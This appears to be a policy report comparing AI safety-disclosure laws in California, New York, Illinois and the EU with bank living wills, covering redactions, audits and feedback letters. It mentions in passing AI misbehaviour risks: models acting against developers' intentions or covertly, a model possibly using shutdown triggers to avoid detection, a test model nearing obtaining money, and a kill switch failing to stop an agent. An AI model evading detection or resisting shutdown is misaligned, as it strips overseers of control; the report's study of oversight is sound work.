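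New York could eventually publish assessments of individual developers. From 2028 the office must produce an annual report with anonymous information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Only the incident information has to be anonymous, so the office could apparently criticise a named developer's framework, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets or other protected information. But it does not have to assess individual developers, and it may prefer to write about the industry as a whole.

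### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois has gone further than California and New York in requiring outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish frameworks and hire auditors from 1 January 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, with the auditor sending a summary to the attorney general, according to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

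The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
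3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks, transparency and audits. It describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. It also has to explain its methods and what kind of information it reviewed.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
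5. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

This arrangement addresses a weakness in California's law, because someone outside the company can compare the published documents with the complete ones. An auditor could notice that a developer had removed an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret. The Act allows only necessary redactions, so the auditor could report this as a deviation. But the Act does not explicitly ask auditors to comment on redactions, so some may not.

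The developer also controls what the public learns about the audit, because it writes the high-level summary and redacts the report. It has to explain its redactions, but the Act does not require the auditor to confirm them. Even the state normally gets the redacted report, and the developer may still withhold the protected passages if officials ask for access. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from the Freedom of Information Act, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

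The restrictions on note-taking and copying reduce the risk of a leak, but they could make the auditor's work harder, especially if it involves comparing long technical documents from memory. The Act lets developers impose such restrictions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and sets no explicit limit on how burdensome they may be. Overly burdensome restrictions might violate the auditor's right of access, though a court would probably have to decide when they do.

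The developer hires and pays the auditor and can choose another the following year. Linking the fee to the result is illegal, but an auditor that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, and it gives the state no role in approving the auditor.

An audit under the Act mostly checks compliance. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor can find that a developer failed to run a test it had promised. But if a framework's danger threshold is too high, the developer can follow the framework and still release a dangerous model. Auditors can recommend better policies and processes when they find deviations from the law, but the Act does not require them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

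Illinois otherwise mostly follows the other two states. It allows redactions on the same grounds, receives confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The summaries in transparency reports must also be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare models. The state's own annual report, due from 2029, may include anything the emergency management agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

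### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, but providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says that independent experts drafted the code's chapter on safety and security, which concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

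Providers that sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put such a model on the market. The report describes how the provider identified and analysed systemic risks and what it did to reduce them, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires providers to give the AI Office both the safety framework and the model report unredacted, except for any redactions to the report that national security law requires.

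The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code therefore gives the regulator more than any of the state laws does, but it guarantees the public less than California's law, which requires a summary of the risk assessments whenever a large developer releases a new model. European readers can fill some of the gap with the documents that the same companies publish for California.

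According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them. With a full report and access to the model, the Commission's AI Office could check a developer's claims itself. But the code does not require the office to publish its conclusions, so outsiders may not learn whether it found a report convincing unless it takes public action.

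### How the laws affect voluntary documents

Developers published safety frameworks before any state required them. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that this was already industry practice among the major companies. Developers can still publish more than the law requires, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports, but SB 53 applies only in part to such documents.

The duty to explain redactions covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. If a developer publishes a risk report voluntarily, it can apparently remove passages without giving a reason or keeping the full text. However, a frontier developer cannot make materially false statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a voluntary report, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

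A developer can make a voluntary promise enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it promised there to issue a risk report twice a year and did not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could drop the promise by changing the framework, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. These rules make a broken promise easier to notice, but they may also discourage developers from including ambitious promises in the framework, since a separate voluntary policy carries less legal risk.

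### Whether developers publish enough and follow their frameworks

The legislatures of California and New York both thought that voluntary publication was inadequate. The California Legislature found that not all developers were providing reports "consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public, and the New York State Senate text contains nearly the same finding. This is weak evidence about any particular company, because neither text identifies a developer or shows how much information was missing, and both findings serve to justify the law that contains them.

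A published document also cannot show on its own whether the developer follows it. A reader can check whether a framework covers all ten subjects, and whether a transparency report mentions the tests that the developer promised in the framework. But if the developer reports that the model passed those tests, the reader usually has to trust the developer. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they generally cannot repeat tests of earlier versions or of a model without its safeguards.

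Employees are in a better position to notice a false claim. California forbids frontier developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and normally have to share the reports and their responses with directors every quarter. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so these protections do not cover them. Contractors may do some of the safety testing, so the law could leave people who know about problems unprotected.

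From January 2027 the attorney general must report each year on what employees have disclosed, without naming developers. These reports may indicate how often staff suspect violations, but readers will not be able to tell which published documents to distrust. The Illinois audits, required from 2028, should provide better evidence because each covers a named company and the auditor will have seen the complete documents.

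### The four regimes compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Voluntary; the Commission has enforced the underlying AI Act rules since August 2026 |
| What developers publish | Framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
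| Grounds for removing information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must developers explain redactions? | Yes, as far as secrecy permits | Yes, as far as secrecy permits | Yes, as far as secrecy permits | Not specifically |
| Who receives the full documents | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps removed information for five years | Nobody automatically, though the new office may require developers to send it their frameworks | The independent auditor | The AI Office, subject to national security law |
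| What else authorities see in confidence | Summaries of internal-use assessments, and incident reports | The same | The same | Reports of serious incidents |
| Published verdict on a named developer | None required | None required, but the office's annual report could include one | The auditor's findings on compliance, after the developer's redactions | None required |

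## How well does the living-will model fit AI safety documents?

The bank agencies have published their verdicts on named companies' living wills since 2016, but none of the laws and codes for AI developers requires an authority to do the same for a named company's safety documents. Several writers have proposed regulating AI developers more like banks, though they mostly had other parts of bank regulation in mind.

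### Who has compared AI developers with banks

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a conference paper, makes the closest comparison. It matches six mechanisms of post-2008 bank regulation with possible AI counterparts. The counterpart of a living will is a plan, written in advance, for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Mehta expects such plans to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. For example, a developer might discover that its security monitoring runs on the model it would have to switch off. For disclosure, Mehta borrows from "Pillar 3", the international templates for what banks publish about their risks, and does not discuss the public sections of living wills. The paper sets out a design and reports no experiments.

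Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and demand changes when they see a worrying pattern. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes requiring developers to accept similar supervision before they train models above a certain size. This would give officials a lot of discretion, and *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of the paper, recommends it only where no other approach can achieve the government's aims.

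In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover whole companies, such as those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They point out that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. By this reasoning, a risk report on a whole company resembles a living will more closely than a system card for one model does.

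Others draw on finance more loosely. Retail Banker International reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the committee that sets international bank standards, called financial regulation a blueprint for AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites Lehman's collapse as a reminder of what poor transparency can lead to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal for AI safety documents on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, but not banking.

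We found no published work that compares the public and confidential sections of living wills with AI safety documents, so the comparison below is our own.

### Which features regulators could copy

| Feature of living wills | Nearest AI equivalent | Could regulators copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of public topics | State laws list topics for frameworks and transparency reports, but not for full risk reports | Yes, easily |
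| Full copy held by an authority | The EU's AI Office receives one; American states generally do not | Yes, with strong security |
| Defined grades of weakness | Developers grade their own risks, and outside researchers score frameworks | Yes for gaps in the evidence, but less easily for the level of danger |
| Published feedback letters | Reviews by METR, at the developer's invitation | Yes |
| Deadline and sanctions | American states can punish false statements and broken promises; the EU can also restrict models | Only with a legal standard for what is safe enough |
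| Two agencies that must agree | None | Yes, but it would weaken the system |

A regulator writing a similar list of topics for risk reports should not copy the bank list too closely, because the bank list omits the obstacles to the plan that the bank itself has found. Anthropic already publishes a good deal of this kind of information voluntarily. The blogger thezvi criticises much of the company's August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

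AI practice has been ahead of bank practice in reviewing redactions. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose public benefit did not justify releasing it. It showed the removed text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The joint rule has no such check on how a bank divides its plan into public and confidential sections.

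*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) goes further, proposing that companies give their full test methods and results to government institutes when publishing them would be dangerous. The institutes would write the public summaries, so developers would lose the control that banks largely have over what their own summaries leave out.

Outside researchers have already tried grading AI developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy 50% for third-party replication of its tests, because the developer promises to share materials but does not require anyone to repeat the tests. These scores look more precise than the bank regulators' labels "deficiency" and "shortcoming", but they have no legal effect, and they measure what a framework promises more than what the developer does.

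METR's reviews are the nearest equivalent to a feedback letter. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted report and judged whether the information was adequate and the reasoning rigorous. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. METR (2026) published reviews of both the February version and a revised March version and described the differences, so readers can follow how the report changed. In its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different report, METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see. But METR needs the developer's cooperation and cannot order the developer to fix anything.

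Deadlines and sanctions are harder to copy because AI law places no general duty on developers to be safe enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the policy group ARI, found no law or current proposal requiring a developer's safety practices to match its risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposed federal framework in which a government centre would evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A bank that misses its deadline under section 165(d), by contrast, may face sanctions.

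Two developers have since suggested stronger measures to California, in response to an order from Governor Gavin Newsom that asks state agencies for recommendations but imposes no new duties. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), Anthropic proposed on 15 October letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. Five days later, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. Anthropic's proposal is closer to the bank system, because an outside reviewer's finding could lead to a sanction.

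### Dividing one risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering events up to 15 July. The table shows how a regulator might divide some of the report's contents into public and confidential sections, although Anthropic has already published much of this material. The facts come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and from thezvi's commentary.

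| Subject | Public section | Confidential section | Hard to place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that models act against their developer's intentions | The grade of "low", up from "very low" in February, and the reasons | Records of the internal debate, in which senior staff disagreed | Partly. Readers would learn from the disagreement, but staff might argue less frankly |
| Bioweapon filters that did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026 | The dates, the scale (about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges) and the correction | The names of vendors, and how the filters and logs came to be off | Yes, until Anthropic closed the gap |
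| Search for misuse in those chats | The method, and the result: 1,197 flagged transcripts, of which known teams and tests explained all but 62 | The transcripts | No |
| Contractors' misuse of a stolen access key | How long it lasted, which models it affected and how fast Anthropic responded | How the contractors got the key | No, once Anthropic had fixed the flaw |
| "Model 2", which only Anthropic uses | Its existence and approximate abilities | Detailed test results | Yes |
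| Threshold for novel weapons | The old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change | Nothing | No |
| An incident that Anthropic redacted in full | A general description | The complete account | Yes |

Whether the filter gap belongs in the public or the confidential section depends on the date. Anthropic thinks that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, so an early public warning would also have revealed this route to such people. By August, Anthropic had closed the gap and could safely publish most of what happened. A fixed list of topics cannot deal with such a case on its own, so the developer would have to tell the authority at once and the public after the repair.

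Readers' impression of Model 2 depends on which figure is public. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's strongest models, on a general index of capability. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A public section with only the first figure would be accurate but would give readers a poor idea of how useful Model 2 is for building the next model. Competitors might learn something from the second figure, though probably not how to achieve it.

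Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic needed to redact the whole incident. Anthropic had a version of Claude review the draft report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The published review rated the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have released a more general account. An authority with the full text could write such an account itself. The bank agencies did something similar with JPMorgan's foreign branch in 2016.

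A feedback letter that borrowed the bank agencies' grades might read:

> We find one deficiency. For eleven months, your biological filters and logs did not cover your human feedback platforms, and your February report did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. You now think it more likely that you have other such gaps. Within 90 days, list every route by which people can use your models, and test whether the filters and logs work on each one. We also find two shortcomings. First, your threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In your next report, assess your models against both wordings. Second, you removed one incident in full. Publish a general account of it, or explain to us why you cannot. We make no finding on whether "low" is the right grade for misalignment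 risk.

The change of threshold deserves a finding because Anthropic's models might have met the old threshold. Anthropic says they do not meet the new one, but accepts that they may give relevant attackers significant help. A reviewer with the complete report could grade any of these points differently.

The letter's last sentence is its weakest because it leaves open whether the overall risk is low, which is probably what readers care about most. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic's filters work, but has no accepted method for checking the overall risk.

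### Where banks and AI developers differ

An authority needs *examination powers* to check a developer's account against the developer's records. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from its model tests, Rep. Casar sent the company questions. His follow-up letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) listed several that Anthropic had not fully answered. These included which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and how close a model had come to obtaining money. A supervisor with the powers Wills describes could have asked to see the records.

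Developers sometimes answer such questions voluntarily, and METR got replies to more than two dozen about Anthropic's February report. Examination powers also don't always prevent failures, since three large banks failed in 2023 under supervisors who had them. Those failures led Tarullo (2026) to write *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* But voluntary access is least dependable when the answers would embarrass the developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have demanded an outside review of the August report but did not.

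Speed is a more obvious problem, because the bank agencies may take twelve months to review a plan and a developer can release several models in that time. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough on their own in such a fast-moving industry, so regulators need constant access and staff who specialise in one company.

However, reviews of AI safety documents can be much faster than the bank agencies' reviews. METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March, about a month after the first version, and METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February Risk Report by 8 May. These documents are narrower than a living will. Some of the risks also change slowly, because they come from how the company works. The filter gap lasted eleven months, so even an annual review of contractors' access might have caught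 it. OpenAI's proposal to California combines an annual compliance audit with technical reviews whenever serious risks appear in training, testing or internal use.

Safety documents may also contain *details that help attackers*. A leaked living will could start a bank run, but a method for making a pathogen could help attackers for years after it leaked. Wills warns that supervisors with access to such information would become targets too.

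Readers may not need the dangerous details, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the information it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. This may be less true of biology, where the details of a test can be dangerous. Officials could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and keep no copies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests basing some regulators there permanently. Reading documents on site would reduce the risk of a theft like the one at the FDIC, but officials who work there every day might become too sympathetic to the company.

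AI also lacks an *agreed test of "credible"*. The bank agencies never defined the word, but they can calculate whether a subsidiary would run out of cash under given assumptions. Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, and proposes several new measures, including one for how much harm a misaligned model could spread:

*effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

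Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 would get a score equal to 5% of its training compute. A model that could reach nothing outside its test environment would score zero, however capable it was, and would look harmless from its score alone. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for powerful models. The scores depend heavily on such choices, and Mehta acknowledges the objection that they could give false assurance.

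But regulators can start without a formula. The bank agencies relied on judgment for four rounds of plans before they published a framework. An AI authority could start by judging whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR does. Outsiders can do some of this too. For example, thezvi points out that much of Anthropic's argument about misalignment depends on its models being bad at acting covertly, and the company agrees that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

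The American government has already restricted models without a published test. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. ARI (2026) says the administration is preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A letter giving reasons would be an improvement even if the test behind it were imperfect.

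The last difference is that a living will assumes the bank has failed, while most AI safety documents argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. A bank can therefore admit a weakness in its plan without admitting that it is likely to fail. AI developers have more reason to play weaknesses down, because any weakness counts directly against the document's argument.

A plan for shutting down a dangerous system would be a closer match. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them, and reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In its letter to California, OpenAI listed steps such as stopping training, isolating an agent, cutting off its tools or network access, and suspending a service. It also noted that a developer cannot always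 switch off copies of an openly released model on other people's machines.

The split between public and confidential sections in living wills would suit a shutdown plan well. The developer could publish who can order a shutdown, what steps are available and which systems are beyond its control. It would keep the exact triggers confidential, because an attacker, or possibly a model, could use them to avoid detection. But a shutdown plan could not replace the argument that a system is safe. When a bank's plan fails, the central bank can still lend money to contain the damage. Mehta notes that there is no such backstop once a misaligned AI system has spread.

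### What the bank record warns of

Public summaries can become formulaic, like those of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic. Anthropic's risk reports are not yet formulaic, and thezvi found that almost all of the August report was new. But these reports are voluntary and recent. If a law fixed their topics, developers' lawyers would have reason to write as little as the law allowed. A regulator could make it harder to repeat old text by requiring facts that change, such as incidents since the last report and corrections to earlier claims.

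*Split verdicts* would be a problem if two AI agencies had to agree, because the more lenient one would decide the outcome, as it did for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2016. Requiring a second opinion could, however, guard against a single regulator abusing its power. Mehta worries that officials might use safety reporting to coerce developers or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include court review, which would protect developers without giving a second agency a veto. If there were two agencies, they should publish their reasons when they disagree, unlike the bank agencies.

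Silicon Valley Bank's plan was of little use when the bank failed, which is a warning against relying on untested documents. AI developers already rehearse for disasters in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which also mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent. An authority could copy the Bank of England's timed exercises by asking a developer to isolate a particular agent within an hour, and then publish the result.
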